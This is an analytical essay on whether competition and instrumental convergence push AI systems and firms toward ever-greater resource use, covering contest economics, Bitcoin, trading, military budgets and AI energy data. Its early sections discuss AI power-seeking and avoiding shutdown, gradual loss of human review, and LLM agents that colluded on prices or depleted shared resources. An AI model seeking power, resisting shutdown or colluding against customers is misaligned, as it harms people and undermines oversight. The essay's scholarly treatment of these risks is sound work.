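### Would almost any AI want more?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, including acquiring resources. Several philosophers have argued that the usual arguments for the thesis do not establish it.

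Gallow objects that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but trying to become one would take years and probably fail. A common reply is that a superintelligence could get resources with far fewer drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes there are few drawbacks has assumed something about the agent's desires, which were supposed to be unknown.

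Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory by imagining a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. But Gallow finds that the agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose paths that offer more choices later. The last of these biases is the most relevant to resources. Suppose the agent sees ten different prizes, one a day, and may take only one. The first prize has a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite, so nine times out of ten it should wait.

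Money and compute are valuable mainly because they widen later choices, so the result about sequences of choices is the one that bears on resource acquisition, and it gives the thesis some support. But Gallow shows that a bias towards more choices can also lead to behaviour very different from acquiring resources. Suppose a safe option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice between safety and roulette. An agent with randomly drawn desires is then biased towards playing roulette. Whether the bias leads to hoarding depends on which options are available.

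In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis, finding that power, suitably defined, is useful for most possible goals. But he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, so the thesis often fails to predict what the agent will do. For example, whether a million dollars is more power than a million loyal followers depends on what the agent wants to do. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict better when an agent has a real chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives. If so, the thesis is more reliable for a would-be singleton than for one parcel firm among many.

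How much power an agent would pursue also matters. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about countries, that a state can seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor. Thorstad is arguing about catastrophe, but the claim of endless expansion needs an equally strong premise, that an AI would keep wanting more resources whatever else it had to give up.

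Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states an agent can reach. Under most assignments, the best policy moves towards states from which the agent can reach more other states. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most assignments favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjectured from this that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

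Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most assignments favour going there. Either designers could make AI safe by giving it access to a Dreamland, or the number of reachable states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad leans towards the second answer. Training shapes an agent's values, so the danger of most shuffled versions of those values does not show that the agent itself is likely to be dangerous.

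He also argues that language models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly stated goal at any cost. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only goal was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently during a long task.

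The critics have shown that an AI's intelligence alone does not determine how much it would want. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments still hold up well for a narrower class of agents, those with open-ended goals, long horizons, easy access to resources and no competing values. How many future systems will be like this depends on how developers train them and on whether competition favours such systems over more restrained ones. A later section discusses the effect of competition.

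### Handing decisions to AI

Competition can also change who makes decisions. Suppose South's managers approve every price change at a morning meeting, while North's AI changes prices every hour. North can react to a cancelled contract or a traffic jam before South's managers meet. South can keep the meeting and lose some customers, or let its own AI set prices.

Comparing the cost of a human check with the cost of an error gives a rough idea of which decisions people would hand to AI first. If a check costs $50 and one AI decision in 20 contains an error that the check would catch, checking saves money on average whenever an error would cost more than $1,000. If the AI improves to one such error in 200, the threshold rises to $10,000. Competition from a faster rival raises it further, because the delay then costs sales as well as wages. So small decisions should pass to AI first and larger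 ones later, as long as AI keeps improving. More expensive errors justify more human checking, just as they justify more compute.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many such steps could add up to a catastrophe. People could gradually lose influence over society's main systems through existing trends and incentives, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, and observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In the example of the $50 check, the threshold would stop rising if the AI's error rate stopped falling.

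AI companies are a good place to look for this pressure, since they compete hard and have early access to the best models. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work Claude led. Claude has also improved at the judgements involved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

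The gain in speed has been smaller than the change in who leads might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), an account of the company's August risk report, says that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. These figures document growing delegation inside one company, but they don't measure how much of it Anthropic would have chosen without rivals.

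People outside the AI companies also delegate consequential work. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved handing over such tasks. People may still check the results, and the best evidence on how much they do comes from software development.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Ten months later they had roughly doubled it. The company had 3.1 times the volume of proposed code changes it had in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that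 received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

Because the volume of changes had tripled, people reviewed more than twice as many as before and commented on more of them too. Their share of the decisions still shrank, because the total grew faster than they could review. They also slowed the work, as the competitive argument predicts. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance. Towards the end of the study, the company began to let some changes through on automated approval alone.

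The loss of human review did no visible harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of quick fixes. Human review may have been adding little for many of these changes, or the damage may take longer to appear, as security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain, which He and colleagues could not measure. The pressure in this case came from the company's own target. He and colleagues did not compare the company with a rival that kept full human review, so their study does not show whether such a rival would have lost business.

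The change also used a lot of compute. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, while each developer's output of changes rose only 1.7-fold. Some of the twentyfold increase probably came from developers switching from an older tool, whose cost isn't included in these figures.

Evidence from other software projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code for AI research from early 2024 to mid-2026. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% in early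 2024, before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%. AI may have reduced checking most among people who already checked less.

AI review does not seem to solve the problem of volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no sign that using AI for review removed their difficulty in keeping up. Interviews suggested that the rising volume had led some of them to adopt AI review. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without a person. Following this advice may delay a company's products, and how much that costs depends on what its rivals do.

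## Contests and how much rivals spend to get ahead

Suppose North and South, the two parcel firms, compete for a contract that will bring the winner $1 million. Each can improve its chances by spending more on its bid, but the loser does not get its money back. Economists call this a contest. If both firms raise their spending from $10,000 to $250,000, each still has an even chance of winning, but together they have spent another $480,000.

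North and South don't stay at $10,000 because either could gain by outspending the other. In the standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, as in a raffle where every dollar buys one ticket. If South spends $10,000, North does best to spend $90,000, which gives it a 90% chance. South's best reply is $210,000, North's is then about $248,000, and South's is about $250,000. Spending stops rising there because a further dollar from either firm would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. The prize's limited value gives the firms a reason to stop, which they lacked in the example where they kept buying more computing power.

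The same reasoning works for any number of rivals. Let V be the value of the prize, x one rival's spending and X everyone's spending together. The rival expects a profit of Vx/X − x. One more dollar raises its chance of winning by about (X − x)/X², so it should keep spending as long as V(X − x)/X² is greater than 1. With n equal rivals, X is nx, and setting the expression equal to 1 gives

x = (n − 1)V/n².

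Together the rivals spend n times as much, or (n − 1)V/n. For a prize of $1 million:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 3 | $222,000 | $667,000 | $111,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $100 |

Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend nine tenths. Adding rivals brings total spending closer to the prize's full value, but never above it.

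This matters for step 4 of the argument, that every surviving actor keeps expanding. If a $1 million contract comes up every year, North and South spend $500,000 on it every year, so their spending doesn't grow. If the contract's value grows by 3% a year, so does their spending. After the initial climb, spending on a contest grows only as fast as the prize.

The exception is spending that enlarges the prize. If North's new routing software makes delivery so cheap that people order more parcels, the next contract will be worth more. Tullock's model leaves this out because it treats all spending only as a way to beat rivals. Much real spending, including what AI companies spend on chips, probably does some of each, enlarging the prize and helping the spender win it.

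### Close races and one-sided ones

In the raffle, a firm that spends 10% more than its only rival wins 52% of the time. In other contests, a small lead in spending raises the chance of winning by much more. Economists model this with an exponent τ. If North spends x and South spends y, North's chance of winning is x^τ/(x^τ + y^τ). The raffle has τ = 1, and as τ grows the contest approaches winner-takes-all, where whoever spends most is certain to win.

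In *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), each rival spends τ times as much as in the raffle, until their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Two rivals together spend half that value at τ = 1, three quarters at τ = 1.5 and all of it at τ = 2. Ten rivals spend all of it at τ = 1.11.

Making the contest more decisive does not raise average spending further, but it makes spending erratic. In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal rivals, each spends a random amount between zero and V, because a predictable rival could be outbid by a dollar. Together they spend V on average, and in half of such contests they spend more. Someone who saw only one contest could easily conclude that competition had pushed both rivals past any sensible limit.

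Unequal strength, by contrast, lowers spending. Suppose each dollar North spends counts for as much as nine of South's, perhaps because North has better software. Repeating the earlier calculation with North's spending multiplied by nine shows that each firm spends 9% of the prize. Together they spend 18% instead of 50%, and North wins nine times out of ten. South spends less because it has little chance of winning, and North can then spend less too.

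*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) reports a similar result for contests made up of several battles, such as a best-of-five series. It proves that expected spending stays below the value of the prize, and identifies discouragement as one of the forces involved. This is a problem for the argument for endless expansion. If better decisions and more resources let leaders pull away from their rivals, as described in steps 2 and 3, the competitors become less equal, and the pressure on all of them to spend should fall.

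### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin, a digital currency without a central bank, comes close to a pure contest between machines. Companies called miners run computers that guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle. About every ten minutes, one of them finds an answer and wins newly created coins, plus the fees that users pay. Digitopoly's *A limit to Bitcoin scale?* (2018) explains that a miner with n of the network's N units of computing power has an n/N chance of winning. These are exactly the odds in Tullock's raffle. More spending does not increase the number of coins on offer, because the software makes the puzzle harder if miners add computers and start to find answers faster, so that answers still come about every ten minutes.

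Anyone with suitable machines can join, so there are many rivals, and the model predicts that they will together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth. Eric Budish's *Trust at Scale* (2025) assumes that miners keep adding computing power until none of them makes a profit.

Better hardware should then change how many guesses miners make without changing how much they spend. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) found that the energy needed for a trillion guesses fell from just over 60 joules in January 2021 to 23.7 in December 2024. With the same number of guesses, electricity use would have fallen by about 60%. Instead, the number of guesses per second rose by 455% and electricity use by 111%. Electricity use has kept rising since then. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports preliminary Cambridge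 estimates of about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, up from 138 in June 2024, when mining used about 0.54% of the world's electricity.

By a rough calculation, bitcoin miners at the end of 2024 were spending two thirds of the value of the prize on running costs, before paying for any machines. They were earning about 164,000 new coins a year, worth $15.3 billion at the price of $93,390. They were using electricity at a rate of 183 terawatt-hours a year, and their running costs in the Cambridge survey were $55.50 per megawatt-hour, which makes $10.2 billion a year.

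The contest model also predicts that spending will fall when the prize does, which fits what happened in Bitcoin mining in late 2026. The price of a coin dropped from about $78,000 to $58,100 during November, according to the German market report *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026). At that price, a year's new coins are worth about $9.5 billion, less than it would cost to run the network at its December 2025 level. Miners switched off older machines, and the network's computing power fell to 8% below its level of a year earlier, the first annual fall since China banned mining in 2021. Some of that power soon returned, and the mining puzzle became 7.61% harder on 27 November, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). It was still about 2% easier than in late October.

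Computing power fell much less than the price did, probably because miners had already paid for their machines and could keep running the efficient ones while they earned more than their electricity cost. The prize was not the only influence on computing power. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* quotes the Bitcoin author Saifedean Ammous, who argues that AI companies now compete with miners for the same sites and power. Core Scientific, a large mining company, plans to leave mining by the end of the year and rent out its data centres for AI. When a contest shrinks, the resources it used may go to another user.

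The contest limits how much rivals spend, but its rules determine what they spend it on. *Optical Proof of Work* (2019) proposes a puzzle that would favour expensive, energy-efficient machines, so rivals would spend more of the same budget on equipment and less on electricity. Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, stopped using computing puzzles in 2022. Its participants still compete for rewards, but they now do it by putting down a deposit, which they can lose if they cheat. This cut electricity use by 99%, according to Cambridge research described in The Block's *Ethereum Merge Cut Electricity Use by 99%* (2026). Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026) puts Ethereum's present use at 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, about one 24,000th of Bitcoin's.

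### High-speed trading

In share trading, firms use machines to compete on speed. When the price of an investment changes on one exchange, offers at the old price remain on other exchanges for an instant. A fast trader can buy at the old price before the seller cancels the offer, and only the first to do so profits. Trading firms pay for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchanges' computers to gain a few millionths of a second.

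Budish, Cramton and Shim studied such opportunities between investments that track the same American share index. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from it stayed the same. Firms had all become faster, so each needed more speed to earn the same profit.

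Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015 to estimate the size of the prize. Ordinary trading records contain only the winners of a race, but the messages also include the losers' failed orders. Shares in each of the 100 largest British companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and gained about £2. These small sums added up because races made up 22% of the trading in those shares. From this, Aquilina and colleagues estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide.

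The $5 billion is an estimate of the prize, not of what firms spend on speed, and it is scaled up from one country's data that is now over a decade old. If it is roughly right, speed alone would not justify spending much more than that, however fast the machines become. Trading could still keep getting faster, because the same budget buys more speed each year. In the same way, the number of guesses made by Bitcoin miners could grow faster than their electricity use. Competition may therefore keep raising compute, measured in operations, for as long as chips improve, but the prize limits how much money and electricity rivals use.

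Exchanges could also remove the advantage of arriving a microsecond earlier by using frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval and then process them together. Aquilina and colleagues, who discuss this design, estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%.

### Why states do not spend more on their armies

Military spending is the most commonly cited example of an endless race, because an army protects a state only if it is strong enough relative to other armies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that military spending worldwide was $2,887 billion in 2025. Spending had risen for 11 years in a row and was 41% higher than in 2016 after inflation.

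Military spending is a small share of the world's output, and that share has changed little, from 2.2% in 2016 to 2.5% in 2025. In 2025 the United States spent 3.1% of its output, and Russia, in the fourth year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, spent 7.5%. Ukraine spent 40%, which gives some idea of how much a state can spend when it has to. If every country spent that share, the world's military spending would be 16 times as high.

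China's military spending is the second largest in the world and grew by 62% over the decade, but it was 1.7% of the country's output at both the start and the end. Military spending can therefore grow substantially without taking a larger share of the economy. China's grew with its economy, much as spending in the contest model grows with the prize.

Military spending can also fall. It dropped after the collapse of the Soviet Union ended the largest military rivalry of the time (Conversable Economist, *Snapshots of global defense spending*, 2026). It can rise again just as quickly. SIPRI's Nan Tian, quoted in the NE Herald, says Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for the American military in 2026 and that the figure could reach $1.5 trillion in 2027. That would be about 5% of the country's 2025 output.

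Several explanations fit the low shares. Conquest may bring in less than it costs, many states are too weak to compete with their neighbours, some rely on allies, and voters also want hospitals and pensions. We can't tell from SIPRI's totals how much each of these matters. But the totals show that states can remain rivals for decades while spending far less than they could, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always pushes everyone to spend as much as possible.

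### When the prize is everything

Writers who worry about endless expansion have in mind a much larger prize than a contract or a province, namely permanent control of all future resources. If an AI system, or whoever controls it, could win that prize, enormous spending would be justified under the contest model.

The value of such a prize depends on how fast the resources grow and how much a rival discounts the future. If this year's output is R, the growth rate is g and the discount rate is r, all future output is worth about R/(r − g) today. World output is about $115 trillion a year. With growth of 3% and a discount rate of 5%, the prize is worth 50 years' output, or about $5,800 trillion. By Tullock's formula, two equal rivals should each spend a quarter of that, or more than 12 years of world output.

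Nobody has that much to spend, so the rivals' means, rather than the prize, limit their spending. Suppose each can raise an amount m. If one spends all of it, the other's best reply is to do the same, as long as the prize is worth more than four times m. In this contest, a rival that holds back does worse, and total spending grows as fast as the rivals' means. A rival may even do better by investing in growth for a while and spending more later. This is the strongest support contest theory gives the claim.

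Rivals might even spend more in total than the prize is worth. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) studies a contest in which each further unit of effort is more expensive than the last. Doubling the prize quadruples total spending, and once the prize is large enough, spending exceeds its value. But a rival that expects to lose money would do better to spend nothing, so this could last only if something prevented rivals from dropping out.

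A contest for permanent control ends when somebody wins it, so competition would not force rivals to keep spending forever. The winner might still expand for reasons of its own, as Bostrom's argument about an AI without serious rivals suggests.

If nobody ever wins, the rivals can keep spending more only as long as their resources grow. Under the formula R/(r − g), the value of the prize rises without limit as g approaches r. But the formula assumes that growth continues forever, so using it to show that competition leads to endless growth is circular.

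The prize may also be worth less to the rivals than its size suggests, because its value to them depends on the difference between winning and losing. If losers can keep what they already own, the rivals are competing only for what nobody owns yet. But if they lose everything, as Bostrom fears, each rival is also fighting to survive. Among SIPRI's figures, Ukraine's 40% comes closest to a contest for survival, and even there the other 60% went to everything else a country needs to keep going.

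### AI agents that share a resource

The contest model assumes that rivals consider only their own gain when deciding how much to spend. AI agents may behave differently, and researchers have begun to test this by giving groups of them a limited resource to share.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses a simple version with agents built on large language models (LLMs). Ten players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 10. Whatever remains is tripled and divided equally. If nobody takes anything, each player ends with 30 units. If one player takes 10 and the others take nothing, that player ends with 37, and a player always gains by taking, whatever the others do. But if all ten take 10, each ends with only 10. As when North and South both raise their bids, nobody has moved ahead, and everyone is poorer than if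 nobody had taken anything. The paper finds that agents' behaviour in games of this kind predicts how well teams of them do scientific work, which is a reason to take such simple games seriously.

Other games last for many rounds and let the resource grow back. An early example was GovSim, a 2024 study of whether groups of language-model agents could preserve a renewable resource. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups failed. The rules are harsher in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), where the stock never shrinks if all the agents cooperate but is gone for good if they all take as much as they can in a single round. This kind of rivalry works against step 5, that the total expands, because the agents destroy the resource they would need to grow.

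An agent could also fail because the shared energy supply is too small. *Draining the Energy Commons* checks for this by calculating what a single planner would do with the same supply. If the planner could make it last and the agents can't, scarcity alone does not explain the failure. The paper describes its agents' overuse as self-defeating and as a failure to coordinate.

More capable models won't necessarily cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. People also tend to start with fairly high contributions in these games and then give less, though their contributions hold up better when players can pay to punish those who give too little. Free-riding by AI agents is therefore not evidence of an unusual drive to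 acquire resources, since they may only have worked out which choice earns them the most under the rules.

How hard AI agents compete depends at least as much on the rules and the setting as on the AI model. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites studies in which language-model agents running competing businesses kept prices high or divided up the market, although nobody had told them to. But in Dagens' vending-machine simulation, one agent undercut the agreed price at once. Firms whose AI systems learned to hold back would spend less than Tullock's model predicts. Customers would lose if the firms held back from cutting prices, but in a contest like the race for trading speed, holding back would mostly save money.

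## Efficiency gains and total resource use in the AI industry

The claim that competition makes rivals use ever more resources is easiest to check in the AI industry, where analysts track chips, electricity and spending. AI companies compete on efficiency as well as size, and getting more work from each chip reduces the resources needed for a given task. Total resource use therefore rises only if the amount of work grows faster than efficiency.

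### When a saving increases use

Suppose North, the parcel firm, has its AI make 1,000 route plans a day, and each plan takes one kilowatt-hour of electricity. New software then halves the electricity per plan. If North still makes 1,000 plans a day, it saves 500 kilowatt-hours. But each plan is now cheaper, so North may start making new ones at noon, when traffic changes.

| Plans a day after the improvement | Electricity used (kWh) | Share of the expected saving lost |
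|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 750 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 200% |

Total use falls if demand less than doubles and rises if it more than doubles. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. When this extra use exceeds the saving, as in the last row, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

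More generally, let e be the resources needed per task, and suppose the price of a task is proportional to e. If demand has a constant price elasticity η, the number of tasks is proportional to e^(−η), and total resource use is proportional to e^(1−η). Halving e reduces the total by 29% if η is 0.5 and raises it by 41% if η is 1.5. Efficiency gains keep raising resource use only while η stays above 1. That is plausible while a product is new and customers keep finding uses for it, but North would gain nothing from a new route plan every second.

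The size of the rebound also depends on what the improvement saves. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers. Five years of electricity for one kilowatt, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, costs only about $3,500. Chips that halved electricity use and changed nothing else would lower the total cost by about 4% at most, which would hardly affect demand. An algorithm that halves the number of operations saves chips as well as electricity, so it could nearly halve the cost.

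If a power shortage prevents a data centre from getting a larger grid connection, more efficient chips let it do more computing with the same connection, and its electricity use doesn't fall.

### How much more efficient AI has become

Efficiency gains in AI are large and began well before the current boom. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute required had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, chips improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient. Together, the two gains would cut the cost of the same result by a factor of more than 400.

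Language models are harder to compare over time because they soon reach top marks on each test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put results from many tests on a single scale so they could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. An earlier estimate, cited by the IEA, is that it halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Over three years, the first rate gives a 216-fold reduction and the second about a 23-fold one, so how fast the compute needed is falling is much less certain than that it is falling.

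Recent figures from Anthropic also suggest that better models don't always need larger training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI's proposal for common limits on AI development, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about five times that number. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that better algorithms were behind much of the recent progress, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. But companies also use compute to run experiments and serve customers, so training a model accounts for only part of their total use.

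Efficiency has improved even faster in serving customers. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported a 33-fold reduction in energy per prompt in the year to May 2025. Most of these gains came from software, since the number of operations the leading chips perform per unit of electricity has risen by only about 30% to 40% a year.

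### What has happened to the totals

Even so, the industry uses more chips, electricity and money every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new computing capacity doubles every nine months, so the chips sold in each quarter have about 2.5 times the computing power of those sold a year earlier. Epoch AI found that growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, after the first version of ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. The computing power of the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By January 2026 the stock was equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

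Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA, in its latest outlook from November 2026, expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase.

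Investment in data centres reached $565 billion in 2025. The leading cloud companies have announced capital spending of $715 billion for 2026, 75% more than in 2025. According to the IEA, that is well above what the American energy sector invests in a year.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing discloses commitments to spend $895.4 billion on data centres by 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) adds that about $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the coming year's payments roughly equal a year's revenue, and the full sum equals about 13 years' revenue. The commitments are for future years, so they do not belong in a total for 2026. They also overlap with the cloud companies'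 investment, because Google and Amazon will spend some of the same money on the data centres that Anthropic rents.

| Measure | Recent change per year |
|---|---|
| Compute needed for a given capability | falls about sixfold |
| Energy needed for a given AI task | falls at least tenfold |
| Operations per unit of electricity, leading chips | up 30–40% |
| Computing power of all AI chips | up about 3.3-fold |
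| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | up 50% (2025) |
| Capital spending by leading cloud companies | up 75% (2026 plans) |

These figures give a rough estimate of how much AI work has grown. In 2025, AI-focused data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity as the year before, while a given task took at most a tenth as much energy. If all the electricity had gone to one fixed kind of task, the data centres would have done at least 15 times as many of those tasks. The main AI companies reported three times as many users, so the work per user would have risen at least fivefold.

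Much of that increase came from harder tasks. The IEA estimates that a short text answer from a mid-sized model takes about 0.05 watt-hours of chip electricity, while a job in which an AI agent reasons through several steps takes about 50 watt-hours. People used the savings per task to give AI much bigger jobs. The rebound effect explains only part of this, because the models also became more capable, and people would have used them more even at the old prices.

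AI could also reduce energy use elsewhere even as data centres use more electricity. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 terawatt-hours) a year by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is several times what data centres use. But these savings would make goods cheaper, so they could have a rebound effect of their own.

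### The 2010s, when electricity use hardly rose

Total resource use does not inevitably rise as a competitive computing industry grows. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the world's data centres used only about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although their computing output had grown about 6.5-fold. Servers had become more efficient, and software let several customers share a machine that would otherwise have been partly idle. Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which waste less power on cooling.

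Some of those savings were available only once. Older data centres use 0.5 to 0.7 units of electricity on cooling and other overheads for every unit that reaches the computers, while the best large ones use 0.1 to 0.2. Moving from an old site to a new one can save a company about a quarter of its electricity, but leaves little overhead to cut.

Computing growth has sped up more than efficiency gains have. The earlier 6.5-fold increase over eight years was about 26% a year, and efficiency gains of about the same size kept electricity use level. The efficiency of AI chips has recently improved at least that fast, but their combined computing power has grown by about 230% a year. Electricity use has risen less than these two rates would imply, perhaps partly because companies have not yet switched on all the chips they have bought.

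Cloud companies, some of which are now among the largest buyers of AI chips, also competed for customers in the 2010s, yet electricity use stayed flat for most of that decade. Competition alone therefore cannot explain the rise since then.

### How much of the rise comes from rivalry

Ordinary demand explains much of the growth in resource use. Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion worth of short-term capacity at much higher prices. A company without rivals would also have had a reason to serve paying customers, but it might have raised its prices or made them wait. Anthropic's customers could have gone to OpenAI or Google.

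A textbook model that the economist Augustin Cournot published in 1838 gives an idea of how much such competition can raise output. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls in a straight line as total output rises. With n equal firms and constant unit costs, the industry produces n/(n + 1) of what it would under perfect competition. A monopolist produces half of the perfectly competitive output, two firms produce two thirds, and ten produce 91%. More competition can therefore at most double output, and only once, so it can't explain why the computing power of the world's AI chips more than triples each year.

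Competition could have a lasting effect on resource use by speeding up innovation. If rivals keep finding cheaper ways to run AI, total resource use will keep rising, but only as long as the rebound, meaning the extra computing customers want at each lower price, exceeds the savings.

Cheap capital and public subsidies have also helped. At least 37 American states offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025. AI companies that normally pay for investment from their own cash borrowed about $200 billion that year, and in 2026 capital spending will absorb almost all the cash that the leading cloud companies generate. But when investors became more cautious in the second half of 2025, the companies still announced plans to raise spending by 75% in 2026. If cheap capital had been the main cause, those plans should have weakened too.

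Competition between chip suppliers can also make it easier for AI companies to get capital. In one deal, banks and an investment firm are financing a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion. According to UA.News, the analyst Gil Luria thinks Broadcom needs such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which also supports the financing of some large customers.

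Expected profit is even harder to separate from rivalry. A company may build a data centre because it expects a good return, or because it fears that a competitor will otherwise take the whole market. The IEA sees the surge in spending as a sign of both optimism about demand and stiff competition to capture it. It also says that competition and users' expectations lead companies to offer more capable models than many tasks need. This is the clearest sign that rivalry increases the resources used per task, but the IEA does not estimate how much electricity this practice wastes.

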